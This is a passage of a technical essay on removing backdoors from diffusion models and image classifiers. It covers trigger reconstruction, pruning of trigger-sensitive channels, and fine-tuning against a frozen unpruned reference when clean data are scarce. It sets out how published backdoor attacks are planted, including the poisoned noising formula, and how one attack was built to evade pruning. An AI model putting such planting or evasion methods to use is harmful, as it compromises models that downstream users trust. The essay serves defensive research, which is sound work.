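# Repairing a pruned model by matching its unpruned original when clean data are scarce

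## What is being repaired, and what does pruning damage?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. It appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. A defender who finds one can prune the model (remove weights or whole units from the trained network) to try to eliminate it. Pruning also harms the model's clean utility, which is how well it does its normal task on inputs without a trigger. Fine-tuning (further training of the existing model) can restore some of that utility, but it needs data the defender trusts, and someone who downloaded the model from a stranger usually has little. One remedy keeps a frozen copy of the unpruned model and trains the pruned one to give the same outputs on clean inputs. The frozen copy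 still contains the backdoor, so it is not at all obvious that this is safe.

The standard example of a backdoor comes from image classification. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign recogniser to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. They poisoned the training set by adding pictures of signs with the note attached, under the wrong label. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. Such attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output. Testing only ordinary signs doesn't reveal this rate. The backdoor remained after Gu and colleagues retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the network did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

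### Diffusion models, and how to backdoor one

A classifier gives a label. A diffusion model produces a whole image, and it does so by removing noise in many small steps. Its training runs the other way, from image to noise. Take a clean image x, draw random Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

The result x_t is the noised input. The timestep t sets the noise level through ᾱ_t, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as t grows. The image is almost unchanged at t = 1 and almost entirely noise at the last timestep T, which is commonly 1,000. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, the image gets weight 0.8 and the noise gets weight 0.6, so a pixel of value 0.5 with noise of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

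The network, written ε_θ because its weights are θ, receives x_t and t and outputs a guess at ε. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

averaged over images, timesteps and noise draws. When the images are the defender's own samples, this is the clean loss.

Guessing the noise is enough to make pictures. Sampling starts from pure noise x_T. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current x_t, and the sampler subtracts a scaled share of the estimate to reach the next, slightly cleaner image. The average of that next image is

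(1/√α_t)·(x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t))

where α_t is the single-step version of ᾱ_t (ᾱ_t is the product of all the α's up to t). The sampler adds a little fresh noise, except at the very end, and repeats. In the basic method, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model or DDPM, the same network runs about a thousand times for one picture. Faster samplers need around fifty steps. Either way, a small systematic error in the noise estimates gets many chances to affect the result, which matters once somebody starts deleting parts of the network.

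In 2023 Chou, Chen and Ho, in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, planted a backdoor in a generator of celebrity faces. The trigger is a pattern of eyeglasses added to the starting noise. With ordinary noise, the model draws ordinary faces. With the eyeglasses in the noise it draws a cat, and always the same cat. To get there they altered the noising process for a share of the training images. With y for the cat and r for the trigger image, the poisoned input is

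x_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

so the cat fades out as the trigger fades in, and by the last timestep the network is looking at noise centred on the trigger. They adjusted the noise target to match, so that sampling from there leads back to the cat. On small images, poisoning 5% of the training set was enough for most triggers, and the attacker could start from a public clean model and fine-tune it for a few dozen passes over the data.

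Image quality needs its own measure, commonly the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID is the distance between the statistics of the features that Inception, a pretrained image network, extracts from generated images and from real ones. Lower is better, and ΔFID is the change after a repair. FID is useless for spotting this kind of attack. With half of the face data poisoned, Chou and colleagues got an FID about 10% better than that of the untampered model.

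### What the defender has to work with

The central case here is *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a defence for diffusion models that generate images without a text prompt. *Diff-Cleanse* assumes a strong attacker who may change the training data, the loss, the settings and the noising process. The defender has full access to the weights but does not know the trigger, the target image or the attack method. The defender has a limited clean sample of the original training data, or none. If there is none, the defender generates images with the compromised model, which still produces normal pictures from ordinary noise.

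Recent work still makes these assumptions. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender the same access to the weights, a small set of verified clean samples and no information about the trigger. It repairs the model by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), and it uses a frozen copy of the compromised model as the teacher. Not every defender has access to the weights, though. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for outside auditors when a company won't give them its model. Those auditors can report a suspected backdoor but can't prune the model.

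Jiang and colleagues judge a repair by generating 10,000 images from ordinary noise for the FID and 1,000 from triggered noise for the ASR. When the attacker's target is one fixed image, the attack counts as successful if a triggered output's mean squared difference from the target is below 0.001. When the target is a class of images, such as horses, a separate classifier decides whether the attack succeeded. The fixed-image rule is strict enough to overstate how well the defence works, because a repaired model could score as fully clean while still drawing a recognisable but somewhat distorted version of the target.

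### Reconstructing the trigger and choosing what to cut

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to find a substitute for it. Jiang and colleagues search for one by using the fact that a working trigger makes the outputs alike. They add a random pattern to a batch of noise and let the model generate images. CLIP, an image encoder, maps these images to vectors, with similar images close together. The similarity loss is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. Gradient descent then adjusts the pattern to reduce this loss, for at most 100 rounds.

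Similarity alone misleads the search because clean diffusion models also have patterns, not planted by anyone, that make their outputs collapse, usually into solid black or random static. A second term, the entropy loss, therefore penalises images whose pixel values are too uniform or too random to be a picture someone chose. Against the Chou attack, detection accuracy was 1.00 with the entropy term and 0.65 without it.

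The defence flags a model as backdoored when at least half of the generated images are near-copies of one another. Detection was almost always correct across 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, and on small-image models the search took between two and nine minutes on one graphics card. The reconstructed trigger rarely looks like the attacker's, but it still activates the backdoor. The pruning stage seems to work even with poor reconstructions. Pruning with triggers that only weakly activated the backdoor still brought the ASR of the real trigger close to zero. The search depends on triggered outputs resembling each other, so an attack with varied outputs would presumably evade it.

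Once the defender has a trigger, they look for the channels that respond to it. In a convolutional network, a filter is a small array of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, and a channel is the map of responses that one filter produces. Structured pruning removes whole channels or blocks, which makes the network physically smaller. Unstructured pruning sets weights to zero but leaves them in place, so later training can change them again. When Jiang and colleagues zeroed the trigger-sensitive channels in place, the backdoor survived in altered form, and the attacker's target image began to appear even in clean sampling. They therefore remove the channels entirely.

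To choose which channels to remove, they estimate how much the loss would change if a given weight were zero. For a small change, this is approximately the weight times the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. A channel's score is the sum of |weight × gradient| over all its weights. They don't have to delete each channel in turn and test the model again, so the whole removal stage takes about a minute.

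Each channel gets two such scores:

- The clean score uses ordinary noised inputs, made with the formula above.
- The triggered score uses the same kind of input with the reconstructed trigger added. The defender doesn't know how strongly the attacker mixed in the trigger at each timestep, so the method assumes a weight that rises in a straight line from almost 0 to 1.

The defence subtracts each channel's clean score from its triggered score and, in every layer, removes the channels with the largest difference. Here is a made-up layer with three channels of two weights each.

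| Channel | Weights | Clean gradients | Clean score | Triggered gradients | Triggered score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.4 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 1.0, −0.5 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

For channel C, the clean score is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 and the triggered score is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.00. If the defender removes only one channel, the rule selects C because it carries most of the backdoor. Channel A stays because it contributes more on clean images than on triggered ones. By the clean score, removing C does six times as much damage as removing B, which contributes almost nothing on clean images.

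This scoring may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the weight-times-gradient estimate holds for small changes, but deleting an entire channel is a large one. Second, Jiang and colleagues compute both scores only at timesteps above 950 out of 1,000, where the input is close to pure noise, because the triggered loss is large there. The clean loss, however, is large at low timesteps, so a channel that does its clean work late in sampling, on fine detail, could get a low clean score and be pruned. They report that varying the cut-off made little difference on three attacked models, which is somewhat reassuring.

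In practice the method removes 1% to 2% of the channels in each layer, or two to four channels out of 200. It then fine-tunes the pruned model with an added loss term that pulls its outputs towards those of the unpruned original. After fine-tuning, the average FID for each group of models was still roughly two to four points worse than before the repair.

### Why so small a cut hurts clean output

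Removing a backdoor will probably harm the network's normal performance, because the backdoor is unlikely to sit in parts the network doesn't otherwise use. Gu and colleagues point out that an ideal attacker would add a second network to detect the trigger, but can't because the user has fixed the architecture in advance. The attacker can only choose the weights, and so has to fit the trigger detector into the same layers that perform the network's normal task.

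The overlap should, if anything, be greater in a diffusion model, because one network estimates the noise at every timestep of both processes. A filter that detects edges in a partly denoised face is also useful for a partly denoised cat, so pruning it degrades both images.

A comparison in Diff-Cleanse supports this, although Jiang and colleagues present it for another purpose. They ran their method against Diff-Pruning, a compression technique that ignores the trigger and removes the channels that contribute least to clean sampling. Removing 2% of the channels left both the backdoor and the clean performance largely intact, and Diff-Pruning had to remove between 5% and 13%, depending on the model, before the backdoor was gone. If the backdoor were in idle channels, it should have disappeared almost at once, so the channels that carry it are mostly not the ones that clean sampling can best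 spare. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) also supports this. The defence tested there pruned neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs, on the old theory that they contain the backdoor, and no amount of pruning gave both high clean accuracy and a low ASR.

Work on classifiers has started to allow for components that the backdoor and the clean task share. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, learn a pruning mask that removes the backdoor and keeps the clean task, along with an inverse that does the opposite. They found it impractical to assign every component to one task or the other, because this would have to leave two working networks with no empty layers while keeping the pruning light. They therefore keep most components in a shared backbone that neither mask can prune, and divide only a selected few between the two tasks.

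The worst pruning result for diffusion models comes from Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*. They studied diffusion models that filter possibly tampered images by adding noise and then removing it before a classifier reads the image. Their backdoor makes the filter turn triggered images into ones the classifier gets wrong. Before any defence, the classifier was right on 89% of clean images, and the targeted attack success rate (ASR) on triggered images was 78%. They then applied adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons most sensitive to small adversarial perturbations, using the full clean dataset, far more data than the Diff-Cleanse defender has. By the time the ASR had fallen below 20%, clean accuracy was below 25%. A more aggressive setting brought the ASR to nearly zero and clean accuracy to around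 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Li and colleagues conclude that training had entangled the backdoor process with the normal one, so pruning could not separate them.

Diff-Cleanse prunes only 1% to 2% of the channels, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' findings. Their pruning method may have caused some of the damage they saw. Chou and colleagues had already tried adversarial neuron pruning on their own backdoored models, as a way to recover the target image, and found it very sensitive to the learning rate. Its error exploded when they raised the rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Li and colleagues also proposed entanglement to explain their accuracy figures, but did not directly measure which neurons serve which process.

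The attacks also differ, which probably matters more. Li and colleagues train the model to turn a noised triggered image back into the same image, trigger included. This is very close to what the model already does with clean images, so the backdoor may have hardly any separate mechanism to find. A backdoor that turns eyeglasses-shaped noise into one particular cat has to do something the clean model never does, and a few channels may well specialise in it.

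Jiang and colleagues tested how far an attacker could deliberately reduce that difference. They added a term to the attacker's training loss that penalized the distance between the model's responses to clean and triggered noise, so that fewer channels would stand out. With a light penalty, the attack succeeded, but pruning still removed the backdoor. When they made the penalty ten times heavier, the model's clean images got steadily worse during training and the attack failed. Apparently, an attacker who needs the model to produce faces from clean noise and a cat from triggered noise can make the two responses only so similar before the model stops working.

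## Why can a defender with few clean samples not simply retrain or fine-tune?

After pruning damages a model, a defender would ordinarily train a new one or fine-tune the damaged one on whatever clean samples they have. Training a new model takes computing time and a full training set. Fine-tuning takes little time, but a small sample is a poor substitute for the full set. For most of the models in papers on backdoor defence, only data is scarce, though the papers tend to treat compute as scarce too.

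### What training again would cost

Jiang and colleagues timed their defence on a single V100, a graphics card from 2017, using diffusion models that generate CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. The table covers models backdoored in three ways. VillanDiffusion is a later attack by Chou's group that also works with faster samplers, and TrojDiff is an attack whose target can be a whole class of images.

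| Attack | Training from scratch | Trigger search | Pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou attack | 25.2 hours | 8.4 min | 61 s | 40.4 min |
| VillanDiffusion | 51.5 hours | 5.2 min | 59 s | 42.7 min |
| TrojDiff | 18.4 hours | 2.2 min | 54 s | 38.5 min |

The whole defence takes 42 to 50 minutes, or 2% to 4% of the training time. Most of that is fine-tuning, in which Jiang and colleagues make 40 passes over 6,000 images. They note that more passes and more images would give a better model, but they chose these limits because they assume a defender with a small budget.

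The saving is real, but it is a weak argument for repairing these particular models. A day or two on one old graphics card is cheap. Anyone who held the 50,000 clean images would do better to train a new model, which would not inherit the backdoor and would need no trigger search and no pruning. The defender can't do this because they don't have the images. (With CIFAR-10 even that is a pretence, since anyone can download it. The benchmark stands in for cases such as hospital scans, where the model circulates and the data does not.)

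With large models, the defender lacks compute as well as data. The model card of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model released in 2022, lists 150,000 hours of training on A100 cards, or about 17 years on one card, and that model is small by current standards. Someone who downloads such a model could not retrain it even with the data, and may have only enough compute for a short round of fine-tuning. The largest images in Jiang and colleagues' experiments are faces of 256 × 256 pixels, so their timings can't be used to estimate how long a repair would take at Stable Diffusion's scale.

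### Fine-tuning on a handful of images

ResNet-18, the image classifier in many of these experiments, has about 11 million weights. A defender with two images for each of ten classes has 20 images to adjust them with. A huge number of weight settings label all 20 images correctly, but many of those overfit, meaning that they do badly on new images. Once the loss on the 20 images is close to zero, it no longer shows which setting is better. A diffusion model overfits by learning to redraw its few training images.

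Fine-tuning needs fewer samples than training from scratch because it starts from weights that mostly work. But the clean loss has no term that preserves the model's earlier behaviour on inputs outside the sample. This problem can appear even in a model with three weights.

Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with all three weights equal to 1, and the defender prunes the third weight. The defender has one clean sample, the input (1, 1, 1), for which the correct output is 3. The pruned model outputs 2. Gradient descent raises the two remaining weights equally until both are 1.5 and the error on the sample is zero. On the input (1, 0, 0), which was not in the sample, the original and pruned models both output 1, because the third weight does not affect the result. After fine-tuning, the output is 1.5, so fitting the one sample has introduced an error on an input that the pruned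 model handled correctly.

Dunnett and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy image classifiers lose when a defender repairs them with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. They tested 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate, and report the median fall as a percentage of the model's accuracy before repair. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly, reduced accuracy by 19.0% with two images per class, 3.6% with ten and 0% with a hundred. SAU, which also trains the model to resist artificial triggers, reduced it by 23.5%, 11.6% and 4.5%.

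Both methods do more than plain fine-tuning, so some of the loss may come from the extra training. The extra training can't explain the trend, though, because only the number of images changed within each method. For FT-SAM, the shortfall is mostly gone at a hundred images per class.

The amount of data a repair needs also depends on how much it changes the model. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that works on the last layer before classification. For each class, the defence computes the smallest shift in that layer's values that would move every clean sample into the class. The attacker's target class stands out because it needs an unusually small shift. The defence then fine-tunes the model to label clean samples correctly both with and without that shift.

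The repair was tested with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, average accuracy over six attacks was 94.2% before the repair. It was 93.9% after a repair with 5% of the data, but 70.2% with 1%. On CIFAR-10, using 1% instead of 5% lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Iwahana and colleagues attribute the collapse to the complexity of the traffic-sign data. I don't think that can be the whole explanation, because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and even fewer images per class at 1%, yet accuracy there fell only from 58.9% to 56.7%.

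Iwahana and colleagues also gave the shifted samples a much higher weight in training for the traffic signs (2.0) than for Tiny ImageNet (0.1). In their tests, accuracy fell as this weight rose. The collapse therefore probably came from combining a small sample with strong pressure to change the model, which a defender has to apply against a stubborn backdoor.

Repair can lower a model's accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, ran several repair methods on models that had never been attacked. Two of the methods retrain the whole network. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean samples, then trains the suspect model to reproduce the copy's internal attention maps. I-BAU alternates between finding a perturbation that misleads the model and training the model to resist it. On clean CIFAR-10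 classifiers, these two methods lowered accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average, and one model ended below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

NAD is a kind of distillation, but its teacher was first fine-tuned on the same few samples. The teacher can't transfer to the student anything it lost in that fine-tuning.

### Backdoors that survive

Fine-tuning can also leave the backdoor in place. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied three backdoored networks: a face recogniser with sunglasses as the trigger, a speech recogniser with a noise pattern, and the traffic-sign detector with the Post-it note. In the face and speech networks, they found neurons that are dormant on clean inputs but activate when the trigger is present, as Gu and colleagues had found for traffic signs.

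Fine-tuning on clean data leaves such neurons as the attacker set them, apart from any general shrinking of weights during training. A typical neuron computes max(0, w·x + b), where x is its input, w its weights and b a constant. If w·x + b is below zero for every clean sample, the neuron outputs zero, and a slightly different w would still give zero, so the gradient for w is zero. The weights leading out of the neuron multiply an output of zero, so their gradient is zero as well.

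Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons from the least active upwards until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount. The first neurons removed respond to very little, and removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them disables the backdoor. Further pruning lowers clean accuracy. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, with accuracy still close to the original. Stopping at a 4% drop in accuracy reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

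"Fine-Pruning: Defending Against Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" also presents an attack designed to defeat its own pruning defence. The attack trains the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Pruning dormant neurons no longer helps, but gradients from clean samples now reach the neurons that carry the backdoor, so fine-tuning can change them. Fine-pruning, which prunes and then fine-tunes, works whether the backdoor uses dormant neurons or shared ones. In the best cases, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% for a 0.4% drop in accuracy.

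Fine-pruning has done less well in later tests. Iwahana and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with 5% of the training set, and the BadNets attack still succeeded every time on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate after fine-pruning was 20% on CIFAR-10, 65% on GTSRB and 33% on Tiny ImageNet. These results may understate how well fine-pruning works, because they pruned only 20% of the neurons, while the original experiments needed to prune 68% to 82%.

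Even where gradients do reach the backdoor, minimizing the clean loss doesn't require removing it. A model that labels every clean sign correctly has the same clean loss whether or not a sticker changes its answer. In the same tests, FT-SAM raised accuracy on a BadNets-attacked traffic-sign model from 95.08% to 95.15% and left the ASR at 100%. On CIFAR-10 it cut the ASR of the same attack to 2.8%. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can measure only accuracy, which looks fine in both cases.

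### Backdoors that return

Fine-tuning can also bring back a backdoor that pruning had suppressed. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues used their computed shift to choose neurons to prune, then fine-tuned the pruned model on 5% of the training set. The table gives the ASR in percent after each step. BadNets and Trojan stamp a small picture on the image, Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and IAB and Lira use a trained network to produce the trigger.

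| Attack | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned | GTSRB, pruned | GTSRB, then fine-tuned | Tiny ImageNet, pruned | Tiny ImageNet, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Trojan | 69.9 | 97.9 | 45.7 | 99.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Blend | 43.6 | 41.6 | 56.1 | 81.1 | 32.6 | 0.1 |
| WaNet | 37.0 | 20.2 | 70.0 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| IAB | 0.3 | 1.5 | 31.1 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
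| Lira | 87.6 | 26.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 68.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 46.0 | 47.9 | 35.0 | 58.7 | 16.8 | 0.2 |

The BadNets result on GTSRB is the most worrying. Pruning had reduced the attack success rate to 0.3%, but fine-tuning on only clean traffic signs returned it to 98.8%, while accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.1%. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on clean images from 90.7% to 93.5%, almost the level before pruning.

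Fine-tuning does not always bring the backdoor back. On Tiny ImageNet, it removed nearly everything that pruning had missed, and on the other two datasets it weakened the WaNet backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues don't explain the difference. Where the backdoor does return, the reason may be that pruning a late layer blocks the trigger signal there while earlier layers still detect the trigger. Fine-tuning would then strengthen the surviving connections to make up for the missing ones, as in the three-weight model above, and some of those connections also carry the trigger signal.

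The pruning method may also matter. Jiang and colleagues report that backdoors in diffusion models tend to re-emerge during fine-tuning after unstructured pruning, because the zeroed weights can become nonzero again. When they deleted whole channels instead, fine-tuning with the clean loss alone did not bring the backdoor back. The attack success rate stayed 0.82 to 1.00 below its starting value in all eight groups of models they compared. They also prune every layer, so less of the chain remains.

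### Finding the units to cut takes fewer samples

The papers that introduced two pruning methods report good results from very small clean sets. These results only seem to contradict the points above, because both methods use the samples to decide what to remove, and neither retrains the network on its task.

Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) in 2021. Each neuron gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. The method searches for small changes to the neurons, up to a limit such as 30%, that most increase the loss on clean samples. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to make the model assign clean images to the attacker's class, much as the trigger would. The method then adjusts the masks to keep the loss low with and without the changes, repeats both steps, and prunes the neurons whose masks fall below a threshold. Wu and Wang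 reported that 1% of the training data was enough to remove backdoors without an obvious loss of accuracy.

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which Yige Li, Xixiang Lyu and colleagues published in 2023, first raises the model's loss on a few clean samples until the model can no longer do its normal task. It then freezes the weights and learns a mask over the filters that brings the loss on the same samples back down. The method treats the filters that the mask has to turn down for the clean task to recover as suspect and prunes them.

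Learning a mask over channels should need less data than retraining the weights. A ResNet-18 has fewer than 5,000 channels to mask, compared with 11 million weights to retrain. A mask between 0 and 1 can only weaken responses the network already has, so it can't memorize the samples the way unconstrained fine-tuning can. The defender also needs only a rough ranking of the channels. The error in an average over n samples shrinks as 1/√n, so 16 samples reduce it to a quarter of the spread between individual samples, which is enough to identify a channel whose response to the trigger is many times its response to clean inputs.

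Both methods have performed worse in independent tests. These are Dunnett and colleagues' medians, in percent, for 2, 10 and 100 images per class. The invertible mask is their own method.

| Method | Accuracy lost (2 / 10 / 100) | ASR left (2 / 10 / 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| ANP | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 |
| RNP | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 71.1 / 80.6 / 80.6 |
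| Invertible mask | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 |

ANP and RNP lose no accuracy at the median even with two images per class, but they leave most of the backdoor. The invertible mask removes the backdoor, but with two images per class it loses almost as much accuracy as FT-SAM. None of the ten methods compared had both a median accuracy loss and a median ASR below 10% with two images per class, though several did with ten.

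The results behind the averages vary widely by attack. In Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with 5% of the training set, ANP cut the ASR below 3% for three attacks and left it above 90% for the other three. RNP worked against two of the six. The pruning threshold may be part of the problem. Iwahana and colleagues set RNP's threshold at 0.7 for CIFAR-10, 0.95 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet, and a defender without the trigger cannot directly check which value works.

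Arazzi and Nocera also gave every method clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Their method, LoRAcle, freezes the network and trains a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the weights built from two thin matrices. It changes 8,000 to 16,000 parameters, while the full-model methods change 8 to 87 million. When LoRAcle can reconstruct a compact trigger, it stamps that trigger on clean images and trains the adapter so that the model predicts their true labels. The results cover four datasets, and the models averaged about 78% accuracy before repair.

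| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean ASR left (%) | Median ASR left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAcle | 78.2 | 19.9 | 9.7 |
| ANP | 76.9 | 32.2 | 9.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 72.6 | 32.6 | 12.8 |
| NAD | 64.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| I-BAU | 54.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |

The means follow the same pattern as Dunnett and colleagues' results, with NAD and I-BAU removing more of the backdoor than the pruning methods but losing far more accuracy. The medians are less extreme. ANP's median is slightly better than LoRAcle's, so ANP's high mean comes from a minority of models where it fails badly.

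The accuracy gap is also uncertain. NAD and I-BAU ran on only two of the four architectures, so their averages cover a different set of models. For LoRAcle, fine-pruning and ANP, Arazzi and Nocera kept the checkpoint with the lowest ASR among those within five points of the starting accuracy. They don't list NAD and I-BAU under that rule, which would have ruled out many of the accuracy losses they report for those two methods. The rule also gives the methods it covers an advantage that a real defender wouldn't have, since a defender can't measure the ASR of a trigger they have never seen.

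Pruning damages a model even when it removes the right units, and repairing that damage takes far more data than finding the units. Jiang and colleagues say that a batch of 16 images is enough to score the channels of a diffusion model, but they use 3,000 to 6,000 images to fine-tune the same model after pruning.

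## How does matching the unpruned model's outputs stand in for the missing data?

A defender with few clean images still has the unpruned model, which was trained on the full dataset. Diff-Cleanse uses a frozen copy of it, the reference model, to guide the fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues argue briefly that the clean loss alone is inefficient with few samples and little compute, and that the reference model's outputs reflect training on the whole clean dataset. A little algebra makes this argument exact and shows where it weakens.

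### The losses and the training loop

Let θ be the weights of the unpruned model and θ′ those of the pruned one. For the pruned model, the clean loss is

‖ε − ε_θ′(x_t, t)‖²

The reference loss replaces the added noise with the unpruned model's estimate for the same input:

‖ε_θ′(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Diff-Cleanse minimises the plain sum of the two, with no weights. For 32 × 32 images, the loop runs as follows.

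1. Take a batch of 128 clean images.
2. For each image x, draw a random timestep t and fresh Gaussian noise ε, and mix them into the noised input x_t.
3. Run the pruned model on x_t and t to get its noise estimate.
4. Run the frozen reference on the same x_t and t.
5. Compute both losses and add them.
6. Move θ′ a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, at a learning rate of 0.0002. Leave θ alone.
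7. Continue until the loop has gone through all the images 40 times.

With 6,000 images, this comes to about 1,900 updates. The reference needs no gradients, so running it adds only about a third to the compute for each update. No trigger appears in the training loop. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on images they had generated with the compromised model, so the clean samples also came from the reference.

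### Why the added noise is a poor target

A network that receives x_t can't work out exactly which noise went into it, because many pairs of image and noise give the same mixture. The best it can do is to output the average noise over all those pairs, the conditional mean E[ε | x_t]. For any estimate f(x_t), the expected clean loss at that input splits in two:

E[‖ε − f(x_t)‖² | x_t] = ‖f(x_t) − E[ε | x_t]‖² + E[‖ε − E[ε | x_t]‖² | x_t]

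This follows from writing ε − f as (ε − mean) + (mean − f) and expanding the square, since the cross term averages to zero. Training can reduce the distance between f and the mean, but the remaining variance is the same for every network. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimates this minimum loss, which is above zero even for a perfect diffusion model, to tell whether a high loss comes from a poor model or a hard dataset.

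Each draw of ε is therefore the correct answer plus a random error that averages to zero. Over a large dataset and a long training run, these errors cancel. A perfectly trained reference would output E[ε | x_t] directly, and the reference loss would then equal the distance from the mean with no variance added. The split is algebraic and holds for any data, but a real reference only estimates the mean, and the quality of that estimate has to be measured.

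Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) made the same argument for classifiers in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. An ordinary training label gives one class, even for a blurred photograph that people would call a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40%. If the teacher supplies those percentages instead, the student's loss has the same average, and Menon and colleagues prove that it varies less from one training set to another. They tested this on simulated data with known probabilities, training a linear classifier to separate two overlapping ten-dimensional clouds of points. They used between 5 and 500 samples and repeated each size 100 times. Training on the true probabilities improved accuracy most when there were few samples. This result is a best case because the simulated teacher gave the exact probabilities.

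### What a few samples teach

Suppose the defender has n clean images x_1 to x_n and minimises the clean loss on them completely. The conditional mean now runs over those n images only, and it has an exact formula:

(x_t − √ᾱ_t·Σ w_i·x_i) / √(1−ᾱ_t)

The weights w_i add up to one, and each is proportional to exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t·x_i‖² / 2(1−ᾱ_t)), so the images closest to the noised input receive most of the weight. A sampler that uses this estimate at every step ends up at one of the x_i. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) derives this result, which means that a diffusion model that minimises its loss perfectly can only reproduce its training images.

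Real networks come close to this when the training set is small. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, trained one architecture on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and on all 50,000. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The model trained on 1,000 images produced memorised images 92.2% of the time, and the model trained on 50,000 produced none.

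Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and has the same kind of exact solution. In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 34 million weights on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 10 images, the network nearly matched the exact solution. Its outputs clearly differed from the training images only once the training set reached about 3,000 images.

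These networks started from random weights and trained for a long time. A Diff-Cleanse defender makes only about 1,900 updates to an already trained model, so wholesale copying is unlikely. The formula describes the direction in which the clean loss moves the model, but a short fine-tuning run moves it only part of the way.

### A worked case with one sample

Suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ᾱ_t is 0.5. Both mixing weights are then √0.5, or about 0.71. The defender has one clean sample, x = 1.

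With only that sample, every noised input is 0.71 + 0.71ε, so the network can recover the noise exactly as ε = 1.41·x_t − 1. At x_t = 0 it predicts −1. With the full dataset, x_t = 0 could equally have come from a positive number with negative noise or a negative number with positive noise, so the mean noise there is 0. For any x_t, the mean noise is 0.71·x_t.

Now let the reference be a perfect full-data model, and add the two losses. Write m for the mean over the defender's samples, r for the reference's output and f for the student's. At any given input, the part of the sum that depends on f is

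‖f − m‖² + ‖f − r‖² = 2·‖f − (m + r)/2‖² + ½·‖m − r‖²

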